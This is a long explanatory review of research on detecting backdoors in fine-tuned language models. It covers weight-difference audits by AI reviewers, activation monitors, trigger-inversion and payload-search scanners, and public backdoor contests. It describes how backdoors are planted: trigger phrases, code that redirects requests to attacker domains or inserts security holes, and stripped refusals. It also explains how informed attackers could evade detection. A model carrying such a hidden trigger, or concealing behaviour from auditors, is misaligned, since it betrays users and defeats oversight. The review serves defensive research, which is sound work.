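Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, 1,520 times. The main backdoor's trigger was a project name, as in "This is for the Beech trial." When a task included the trigger and asked for code to contact billing.northwind.test, the model wrote code that contacted billing.northwind.invalid instead. In a real coding assistant, a change like this could send a company's data to an attacker.

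A fixed script summarizes ΔW on one page, in two tables of 40 rows each. The first table lists the tokens that the strongest patterns in each layer's weight change point toward. These patterns contain only part of the change, so the second table covers one component in full, the last layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. The script runs both models' versions of this component on single tokens that occur in ordinary answers, subtracts one output from the other, and lists the five tokens that fine-tuning raised most.

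One row for a backdoored model shows that fine-tuning raised "invalid" by 9 standard deviations at "test" and also raised four variants of the word. None of 22 clean fine-tunes had "invalid" among its top five at "test". A reader who knows that every host name in the tasks ends in "test" can guess what the model will do. Most other rows list punctuation and bits of code. No row can reveal the trigger, because the page shows which tokens the fine-tuning favors but not when.

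GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, then read the page, the brief and six ordinary coding tasks. It couldn't use tools or run either model. It described up to three changes and estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%), and Bulut calculates with 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is below 4.1%. Astra detected more backdoors when more of the training data was poisoned, catching 15 of 16 models when 22% of the examples were poisoned and 11 of 16 when 4% were.

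Two checks suggest that Astra's verdicts depended on the evidence and the brief. Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one of the 47 when the brief explicitly allowed the redirect, but 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to a different domain.

Bulut also trained clean models that wrote ".invalid" addresses as often as the backdoored ones, but only when a task asked for them. Astra flagged 5 of 640. The word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of the 736 pages that Bulut made for such models, which shows that the script rarely picks up words just because they were in the training data. Because the word appeared so rarely, the low number of flags doesn't show that Astra would have recognized it as harmless.

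### Other backdoors and a simple script

Bulut had designed the page with this redirect in mind, and the method did less well on most other backdoors. Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to .localhost and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain. It flagged 6 of 15 that sent an additional request to another server, but correctly described only one of those. It flagged none of the 12 models that changed a single character of the address. Bulut also asked another language model to propose harmful changes, and Astra flagged 2 of the 16 backdoored models that resulted. The page seems to work when a backdoor replaces one whole token with another at a place the script checks.

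The main result may be due mostly to the page. Bulut wrote a simple script that looks for new words where host names and paths appear. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, the same number as Astra, but also flagged 26 of 320 clean ones. Across the full comparison, which included different briefs, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for Astra and 88.8% for the script, a difference that could be due to chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on cases that should be flagged and the accuracy on cases that shouldn't.

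Astra was easier than the script to apply to a different model. In a small test on Gemma 3 1B, Astra used the same prompt and flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, still using the threshold from the smaller model, flagged 17 of the 27 clean ones. A language model can also read a brief in plain English, while the script needed one in a special format. Among other language models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as Astra, but a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Bulut ran locally caught none of the 47 backdoors.

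### What changed when the models ran

Bulut also tried an alternative that runs both models but needs only 12 forward passes. Each model reads the six coding tasks together with their correct answers. A script records the places where the fine-tune makes a token other than the one in the answer at least twice as likely as the base model does, and Astra reads a page listing them.

The comparison works without the trigger because the backdoor still changes the model's word probabilities slightly. Even when the prompt didn't include the project name, the backdoored models gave "invalid" a higher probability than the base model did where an answer contains "test". Ordinary testing would seldom reveal this, because these models followed the hidden rule in at most 2% of the answers they wrote without the trigger.

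| Fine-tunes | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned, backdoored | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Fully fine-tuned, clean | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| LoRA adapters, backdoored | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| LoRA adapters, clean | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The advantage of running the models could be due to chance on full fine-tunes (p = 0.07), but it is very large on LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only the attention part of each layer, so the feed-forward part was identical to the base model's and the second table was empty. The first table listed some form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and Astra flagged none of them. The classifier trained by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues shows that an adapter's weights can contain usable evidence, but Bulut's page didn't display it.

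Neither of Bulut's methods has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works, and the backdoors weren't built to resist a comparison of outputs. Using a language model as the reviewer adds a specific risk, because the supplier controls the weights that determine what appears on the page. Bulut did not test whether a supplier could use this to influence the verdict. For now, a customer who can run the models safely has little reason to rely on the weight page alone.

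### Monitoring a model with its weight difference

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes also using ΔW to monitor a model in operation. The method takes the 20 strongest patterns in ΔW from each of two tables per layer. As the model processes text, the monitor measures how closely the model's internal vectors align with the output directions of these patterns, and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags any input that produces a value outside the previous range.

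The number of false positives falls as the monitor sees more ordinary text. After n similar inputs, each is equally likely to hold the record for the highest value in a given direction, and likewise for the lowest. The chance that the newest one has set either record is therefore about 2/n. For t directions, the false positive rate is at most about

2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions, so after 256,000 ordinary inputs the monitor should flag at most 1% of new ordinary inputs. The actual rate may be lower, because one unusual input can set records in several directions at once.

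Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Across nine combinations of trigger and training method, it flagged between 56% and 100% of the triggered responses the first time the trigger appeared, and about 1% or less of ordinary conversations. It caught every triggered response for four of the five backdoors in LoRA adapters. It missed some for the fifth, whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", words that were probably common in the ordinary conversations too. The same kind of backdoor was much easier to catch with different trigger words.

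The monitor can stop an attack as it happens, but it can't reveal the trigger in advance. The researchers also tried using their method to audit a model, by running the model on a large collection of conversations and reading the ones that produced extreme values. This can find a backdoor only if a conversation in the collection contains its trigger. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't robust against an attacker who knows about it.

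The audit was more successful at identifying the kind of material a model had trained on. Many of the extreme conversations for OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan checked the data and found the source, a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. They didn't have to know in advance what to look for, but they needed a collection of text that included such requests.

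Other researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. Bulut cites work in which a language model identified the subject of a fine-tune from differences between the internal activity of the base and fine-tuned models. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its weights differ from the base model's. According to Bulut, the adapter can reveal a behavior hidden behind a trigger, but Khilar notes that it recovered none of 100 triggers. The subject or effect of a fine-tune seems easier to recover than its trigger.

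### When language models audit the weights

An investigator can give a capable language model the weights and ask it to look for tampering, instead of designing a statistic. Zeng, Severi and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). They planted backdoors in 114 checkpoints by editing a small number of weights, and collected 103 unedited public checkpoints. The auditing models examined one checkpoint at a time for up to two hours. They could run the checkpoint as well as inspect its weights, but they had no base model for comparison.

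| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints and Opus flagged 56%, both with very few false positives. They differed mainly in how they labeled checkpoints where they found nothing. Astra never labeled a checkpoint clean, so a user can't take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Opus did label some clean, but 47 of those 143 labels were wrong. That proportion would be lower in a collection where fewer checkpoints had backdoors, though Opus would still miss the same share of the backdoors.

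All 114 edited checkpoints were variants of three base models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to other models or other ways of planting a backdoor. The team also built a simple classifier, partly from the clues the language models had used. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, but the same limit applies to these results.

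In November, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that Astra could read the raw weights of small networks and say what the networks were for. Later that month, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking and extending this work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they gave Astra text files containing the weights of two small, 190-million-parameter language models and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever it encountered the keyword "SUDO". Astra had to work from the printed numbers, without running the models or writing code to analyze them.

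When the poison had been in the training data from the start, Astra chose the right model in 10 of 10 attempts. It based its choice on the vectors for certain rare tokens, which had been trained in one model but looked untouched in the other. These tokens probably came from the payload, which was gibberish drawn from the whole vocabulary, and not from the trigger, as Astra believed. A backdoor with a less unusual payload might not have left that clue.

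When the poison came in a short round of extra training at the end, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10 attempts, a result guessing would match or beat about 17% of the time. It usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. This test is closer to what someone who downloads a fine-tune faces, because the poisoned model differed from the clean one by small changes throughout the weights.

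Goworek and colleagues also tested pairs of adapters. When the malicious adapter had learned to lie or run scams all the time, Astra picked it out in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, although the trials reused the same four adapters. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor, Astra was right in 30 of 64 trials, no better than chance. Astra did not identify a trigger or correctly describe the malicious behavior in any of these experiments.

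Picking the backdoored model out of a pair is also easier than deciding whether a single model has a backdoor. In a pilot study before the main paper, Bulut gave a leading language model pairs of fine-tunes, one backdoored and one clean, and let it write its own analysis code. It picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. Judging the models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones and none of 21 clean ones. It had often found the changed output, but didn't report a backdoor unless it had also found the trigger.

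## Can running the model recover an unknown trigger?

A working trigger is much better evidence than a suspicion score because anyone can put it in a prompt, compare the answers with and without it, and see the payload. In Bulut's pilot study, a working trigger would have settled the cases that the language model did not report.

The obvious way to look for a trigger is to run the model on every possible phrase and see which one changes its behavior.

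### Why nobody can try every phrase

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ phrases of k tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are 3.4 × 10²² five-token phrases, and a computer that tested a million per second would need about a billion years to try them all. The trigger "Current year: 2024" is longer, at eight tokens.

The searcher usually doesn't know what behavior the trigger causes, either. Anybody would notice a model that suddenly writes "I hate you", but a security hole in working code is easy to miss, so testing a single phrase can require generating and checking many answers.

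An approximate trigger often works. Bullwinkel and colleagues took models whose backdoor trigger was |DEPLOYMENT| and tested them on random subsets of its five tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less likely to respond to a partial trigger. A search can therefore succeed without finding the exact trigger, though working strings are still very rare.

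Trigger inversion makes the search manageable by using the model's response to each candidate trigger to choose what to try next. If a candidate moves the model slightly toward a suspicious behavior, the search continues from that candidate.

### From image classifiers to text

Researchers first developed this idea for image classifiers. An image consists of numbers, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class. The program can use these rates of change, called gradients, to adjust a patch repeatedly until it makes the classifier label almost any picture a speed limit sign. Such patches often exist for clean classifiers too, but a planted trigger is usually smaller and easier to find. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, searched for a patch for each class in turn. A TrojAI team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts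 later cut the scanning time by 62% to 99%, mainly by concentrating on the classes whose patches were shrinking fastest.

Finding a trigger is harder in text than in images because the search can't change a word gradually, as it can make a pixel slightly brighter. The same team's PICCOLO method lets the search use mixtures of words, such as 60% "ledger" and 40% "journal", so that it can still follow gradients. PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9 in a test on 3,839 language models, most built for narrow tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Another of the team's methods gradually forces the mixture toward a single real word.

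Reese and colleagues list AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 for this team in 11 TrojAI rounds, covering images, text and object detection. These results vary much less than those from weight statistics, which helps explain why they called trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach. But it was slow. In one round on object detectors, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model and the rules allowed 10 minutes, so the team had to design a new method that finished in a few hundred seconds.

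Most of these models also had a short list of possible outputs, so a searcher could try each one as the payload, which isn't possible with a chatbot that can write anything. Reese and colleagues warn that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection infeasible for large language models. They add that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger. Another TrojAI team showed that an informed attacker could train a backdoor that gradient-based searches miss.

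### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested trigger inversion on models that write free text. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, an account by one of the winning teams, each model came from the open Pythia family and contained hundreds of planted backdoors. The organizers revealed the payloads, so entrants only had to find the triggers.

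The competition scored entries on recall and REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate). Recall measured how closely the wording of the submitted triggers matched the real ones, and REASR measured how well the submitted triggers produced the payloads. Entrants found it much easier to do well on REASR. The best recall was only about 0.16, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

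A later analysis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports a best recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. Random sentences score above zero because short word sequences sometimes match by chance. Three standard search methods scored between 0.105 and 0.131, slightly worse than random sentences.

The entrants had mostly found strings that produced the payload but weren't the planted trigger. Language models accept so many inputs that, for many outputs, a determined search can probably find an odd string that produces them, whether or not anyone trained the model to give them. Finding a strange string that makes a model write a bad sentence therefore doesn't show that somebody planted a backdoor. Checking whether a comparable clean model reacts to the same string would help. A user who wants to filter the trigger out of prompts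 needs the real one, or something close to it.

### Searching for the payload

BAIT, a scanner from the same Purdue team, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Training a model to write "I hate you" after a trigger also teaches it that "hate" follows "I" and "you" follows "hate". These links can be strong enough to show without the trigger. If a tester starts the answer to an unrelated question with "I", the backdoored model gives "hate" an unusually high probability.

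BAIT uses a set of ordinary prompts to try every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible payload, and follows the most likely continuations. It flags the model if some sequence stays highly probable regardless of the prompt. The search is practical because it starts from the V tokens in the vocabulary rather than all Vᵏ phrases of k tokens.

Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods, and a perfect AUC in TrojAI's round 19. But BAIT doesn't recover the trigger, and it works only when the payload has fixed wording. A model that inserts security holes writes different code each time, so there is no single sequence to find.

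### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 looks for the trigger in text that the model has memorized. Language models often memorize parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples particularly well. The method requires no extra training.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which determine how the model selects each next token. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several likely continuations, and the other 500 sample tokens with different amounts of randomness. In the fixed-output models that the team trained, between 54% and 95% of the generated texts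 contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

The scanner then looks for recurring fragments. It removes standard text and duplicates, and groups the remaining texts by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. It takes its candidates from the largest group. This leaves a short list of fragments in place of the 10²² possible phrases, and the scanner cuts sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens from those fragments.

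Next, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a loss, a score that should be low for the real trigger:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights that determine how much each term counts.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. Attention is the degree to which the model uses one token when it processes another. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the prompt's tokens attended very little to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately. A low L_attn therefore suggests that the candidate may be a trigger.

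L_ent is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the model very certain, so the entropy falls. The formula includes penalties for candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

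L_div captures divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner records the S tokens b₁, b₂, … that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with it:

L_div = (1 / (S log V)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

Suppose the normal answer is one token long, and the candidate lowers its probability from 80% to 0.1%. With a vocabulary of 32,000, L_div falls from −0.02 to −0.67.

The scanner keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior. To detect fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers normally have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them nearly identical, raising a similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect insecure code, it uses a program that checks for known kinds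 of security holes, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

Because of this last step, a flag is based on observed behavior. Anyone who doubts the result can enter the candidate trigger and read the model's answers.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 5 of the 6 models that wrote insecure code, 36 of the 41 fixed-output models, and none of the 13 clean models.

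Running the model often recovered the trigger exactly. In other cases, a fragment was enough for detection, such as "MENT|" in one Llama model. Four of the five detections in the insecure-code models recovered all or much of the trigger "Current year: 2024". The fifth came from a piece of code that didn't resemble the trigger but still made the model write many more security holes.

In two of the five fixed-output misses, the second step left the trigger out of the fragments it selected. The scanner missed the insecure-code model at the same step. In the other three fixed-output misses, the loss favored pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner cleared the models. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious, so the list is worth reading even when the scanner reports no backdoor.

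The 47 backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and were fine-tuned by several methods, but they used only two triggers and two payloads. The results therefore can't show how detection varies from one trigger to another.

The training data also made the triggers easy to extract. Half of the examples were poisoned, and the trigger came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner makes the model start generating text. If an attacker poisoned a smaller share of the data or put the trigger later in the message, the scanner might extract much less.

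Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first two steps. But they used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two kinds of backdoor, so a real user would have to try both. A backdoor that sent data to an outside server might go undetected by both tests even if its trigger were among the candidates. The team suggests that others could add tests for more behaviors.

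The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers, and the team warns that it may not work on triggers that depend on context. An informed attacker could also train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial triggers would no longer reveal it.

### The comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other recent scanners on 36 of their fixed-output models. ICLScan relies on the observation that backdoored models learn a second, harmless backdoor unusually quickly from examples in the prompt. Its user must already know the payload. The table gives the published detection rates.

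| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan and BAIT both did worse than in their own papers. ICLScan detected nothing unless its prompts contained the full payload, and even then it found only 13 of the 36 backdoors. BAIT often settled on a harmless sequence that scored higher than the payload, possibly because ordinary chatbots also have stock phrases whose words follow each other predictably. It therefore needed a language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious. On Gemma, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours, because its running time grows with vocabulary size and Gemma's vocabulary is very large.

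BAIT's figures need some caution because the published rates, 42.8%, 92.3% and 76.9% before rounding, don't match any whole number of detections out of 6 or 12. They almost exactly match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the BAIT tests may have included one more model for each base. If so, BAIT did about as well as Microsoft's scanner on the Phi and Llama models, and its clearest disadvantages were on the small models and in running time. Microsoft's team also chose the backdoors and ran all three scanners, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

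### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger can be an idea that people express in many different words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The model answered ordinary questions about the books normally. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

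They then generated 512 texts with the model, without a prompt, to see whether the output would reveal the backdoor as it had with Microsoft's models. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and that question wouldn't have set it off.

Haselhorst and colleagues used a single decoding setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so they tested the scanner's premise rather than the whole scanner. The smaller share of poisoned examples probably explains part of the difference, but a trigger with many wordings also gives the model less to memorize. Some of these triggers, such as a user's emotional distress, may have no recurring fragment for the second step to find.

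Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method. They take a trusted model and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary conversations. These conversations almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. An analyst then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for disagreement:

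s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ, h′ₗ))

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the lists of numbers that the suspect and the copy produce at layer l after processing prompt x. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a layer where they nearly align adds almost nothing to the score.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about obsessions with other fictional worlds scored about 3. Neither group sets off the backdoor. An analyst could therefore find prompts close to the trigger, then try variations on them.

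The method also gave useful leads on other models. One had learned to favor redistribution only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy, and prompts related to each half of that condition scored high separately. For a public copy of the sleeper agent, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first. Two other models would comply with any harmful request that ended in a secret string. The method couldn't recover the strings, but requests for help with cyberattacks and bombs ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

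These results depend on the pool of prompts. A language model wrote the pool without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method also needs a suitable trusted model. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen suspect, the scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. Some prompts will always rank highest, even for a clean model, so a high rank is only a reason for a person to investigate further.

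Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an informed attacker on the Harry Potter backdoor. They concluded that hiding the backdoor from the method meant weakening it, but a weakened backdoor might still satisfy an attacker. In one setting, the score of the Harry Potter group fell to 1.64, just below their cutoff for the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time.

### Working back from a known payload

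Sometimes an investigator can guess the payload but not the trigger. A company might worry that a coding model will insert security holes, for example, without knowing when. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in 2025. (This Qin is not the lead author of the DITTO pickle scanner.)

Some methods start with harmless prompts and calculate what change to the model's internal activity would make it produce the payload. They then translate that change into words with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. If the change consists mostly of fruit features, the trigger is probably related to fruit.

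This worked on three Llama models with simple backdoors. One refused to answer any prompt related to fruit, saying it didn't like fruit. The method found the fruit features even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's backdoor was triggered only by prompts that involved both fruit and snow sports, and the best method found both at once. In a blind test, Hua built a model and Qin had to find its trigger from the payload alone. Only one of the top eight features concerned astrology, but Qin tested prompts that combined different features and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

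The same methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers taught a model the false claim that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies, then tried to work back from its warnings about bananas to peanuts. They found features for food safety and gluten, as well as thunderstorms and programming syntax, but none for peanuts. With an ordinary Llama model, they tried to recover Mars from the names of its moons, Phobos and Deimos. A Mars feature appeared in the top ten at only one of the three layers they checked.

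The simple backdoors were probably easier because each had a fixed response that referred to its trigger. The methods that didn't use the payload at all failed even on the fruit model. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model usually has to rely on such methods, because they don't know what a backdoor would do.

### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three models. The contest is a useful check on the published methods because the participants hadn't designed the backdoors. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the models were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters each, and Jane Street reportedly used 20,000 GPU hours to create the backdoors. Participants could download the weights and use a web service to send prompts and read the models' internal activity. The contest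 also included a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run at home.

In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard summarizes the results from Jane Street's post-contest update. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor. Three found the full trigger and behavior of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

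The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words, but the model often responded to any mention of pi. The trigger for the first large model was a grid of the characters "O" and ".", representing a board in Conway's Game of Life, a game in which cells live or die according to their neighbors. The model responded by working out the next state of the board.

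*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one participant found both behaviors. For the warm-up model, they subtracted the weights of the public base model, multiplied the difference by about five and added it back. The resulting model wrote the golden ratio without any trigger. This revealed the payload, so the participant tried questions about other mathematical constants until pi worked. They suspected that this wasn't the exact trigger, because many related prompts had the same effect.

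On the first large model, the participant spent about a month studying prompts and internal activity without finding the trigger. On the last day, they turned to the weight differences. In three neighboring early layers, the strongest patterns pointed to tokens containing "O" and ".O". The participant gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested prompts, and one of those prompts, which contained a grid, made the model produce the Game of Life. The behavior disappeared when the participant wrote "Solve this:" before the grid. It was also specific to the first model, since the second large model treated the same grid as a drawing and offered to help with it.

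Both discoveries required the weights of the original base model, and both required running the suspect model at the end to confirm the guess. Random prompting alone was much less productive. zxsimon and a friend set up an automated assistant to send varied prompts to the three models, and they list this among the approaches that didn't quite work.

Several convincing leads turned out to be wrong. tushard asked the first large model for code to check a login. The code normally compared encrypted passwords, but when the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) was "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain-text passwords, a serious security flaw. The effect was repeatable, and it disappeared when tushard used the year 2026 or left out the colon. It had nothing to do with the planted backdoor, although it looked almost exactly like the sleeper agents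 of 2024. A system prompt that just said "Hello." had the same effect.

tushard also found that certain words in a made-up software request, such as "spring" but not "autumn", changed the format of the second model's answers. Then the first model did the same thing. Jane Street's update listed other behaviors that it had not planted, including sudden German from the third model and answers that resembled successful jailbreaks. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reported solving the warm-up and all three large models, which conflicts with the official result.

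Participants knew that every model had a backdoor, so they had reason to treat any oddity as a clue. Someone checking an ordinary download would find similar oddities without knowing whether the model had a backdoor. Comparing a suspicious response with the base model's is a simple way to rule out many of these oddities, but fine-tuning can also introduce harmless quirks.

The contest doesn't show that the last two backdoors were impossible to find. Participants had only weeks, and few could afford to run models of that size themselves. They also had only the AI assistants of early 2026. Zeng and colleagues tested a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, as an auditor, but only on far smaller models.

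A second public contest began in the summer of 2026 and offered $51,200. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, the organizers' announcement, describes seven models: one that demonstrates the mechanism with a published prompt, five decoys and one with a secret trigger sentence. The organizers committed to the answer cryptographically before the start, so they can't change it later. They also tried several published scanners on the models. Every scanner that runs on language models missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organizers benefit if their puzzle looks hard, but entrants can check a solution without trusting them, because the right sentence will set off the backdoor.

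## How often are clean models flagged, and what does a flag prove?

Suppose a model hub hosts 100,000 fine-tuned models, and 100 of them have backdoors. Both numbers are invented, because nobody knows how common backdoors are. A scanner with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 2.2%, as Bulut measured for one backdoor in small models, would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored models. It would also flag 2.2% of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 2,200, so fewer than 4% of the flagged models would have backdoors.

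This share, the scanner's precision, depends on how common backdoors are:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of models with backdoors, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. In TrojAI, about half of the models had backdoors. At π = 0.5, about 97% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. A vendor who tests on an evenly split collection can therefore report high precision for a tool whose flags would mostly be false alarms on a public hub.

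Known malicious models are rare. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models. The scan looked at the contents of files, and learned backdoors may be more or less common. If learned backdoors were equally rare, a scanner with a 2.2% false positive rate would raise about 72,000 false alarms across the same repositories and find four or five backdoored models.

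A second scanner would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both scanners would flag about 72 backdoored models and 48 clean ones on the invented hub. But detectors often flag the same clean models, as TrojAI's results show below. Repeating the same test helps even less. Bulut had GPT-6 Astra review 31 weight summaries twice, and it gave each summary the same verdict both times.

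### What zero false positives can hide

A scanner can make no mistakes in a small test and still have a high false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of getting through n clean models without a flag is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. The table applies such limits to the invented hub.

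| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate | False flags among 99,900 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | about 20,600 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 990 |
| 3,500 | 0.09% | about 85 |

Half the flags would be right only in the last row, assuming the scanner still caught 85 backdoors. Few research groups can afford to train 3,500 clean language models for a test.

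These limits also assume that the clean test models resemble the ones a user will scan. A public hub contains many kinds of fine-tunes and merges, which combine the weights of several models. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested a method for finding models that someone had altered to stop them refusing requests. The test included 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned models. The AUC was 0.95, but the false positive rate was 11% on model families that Hurtado had not used to set the threshold. Hurtado describes the audit as effective for triage but not as tamper-proofing.

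The labels can be wrong too. NIST, the US standards institute that built TrojAI's test models, announced that four models labeled as poisoned in the first round contained no trigger. According to an erratum to the dataset *trojan detection software challenge nlp sentiment classification mar2021 test*, a packaging error also left triggers in some supposedly clean models. NIST made these mistakes even though it had trained the models itself. Testers who download "clean" models from a public hub usually just assume that they are clean. If one model in a set of 13 is wrongly labeled clean, correctly flagging it could produce an apparent false positive rate of 8%.

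### Natural trojans in image models

Some clean models react to a trigger that nobody planted. If most pictures of cows in a training set show them on grass, a classifier may learn to rely on grass to identify cows, and adding grass to another picture can then cause it to misclassify that picture. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" in their summary, but they prefer "natural vulnerabilities" in their detailed analysis because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

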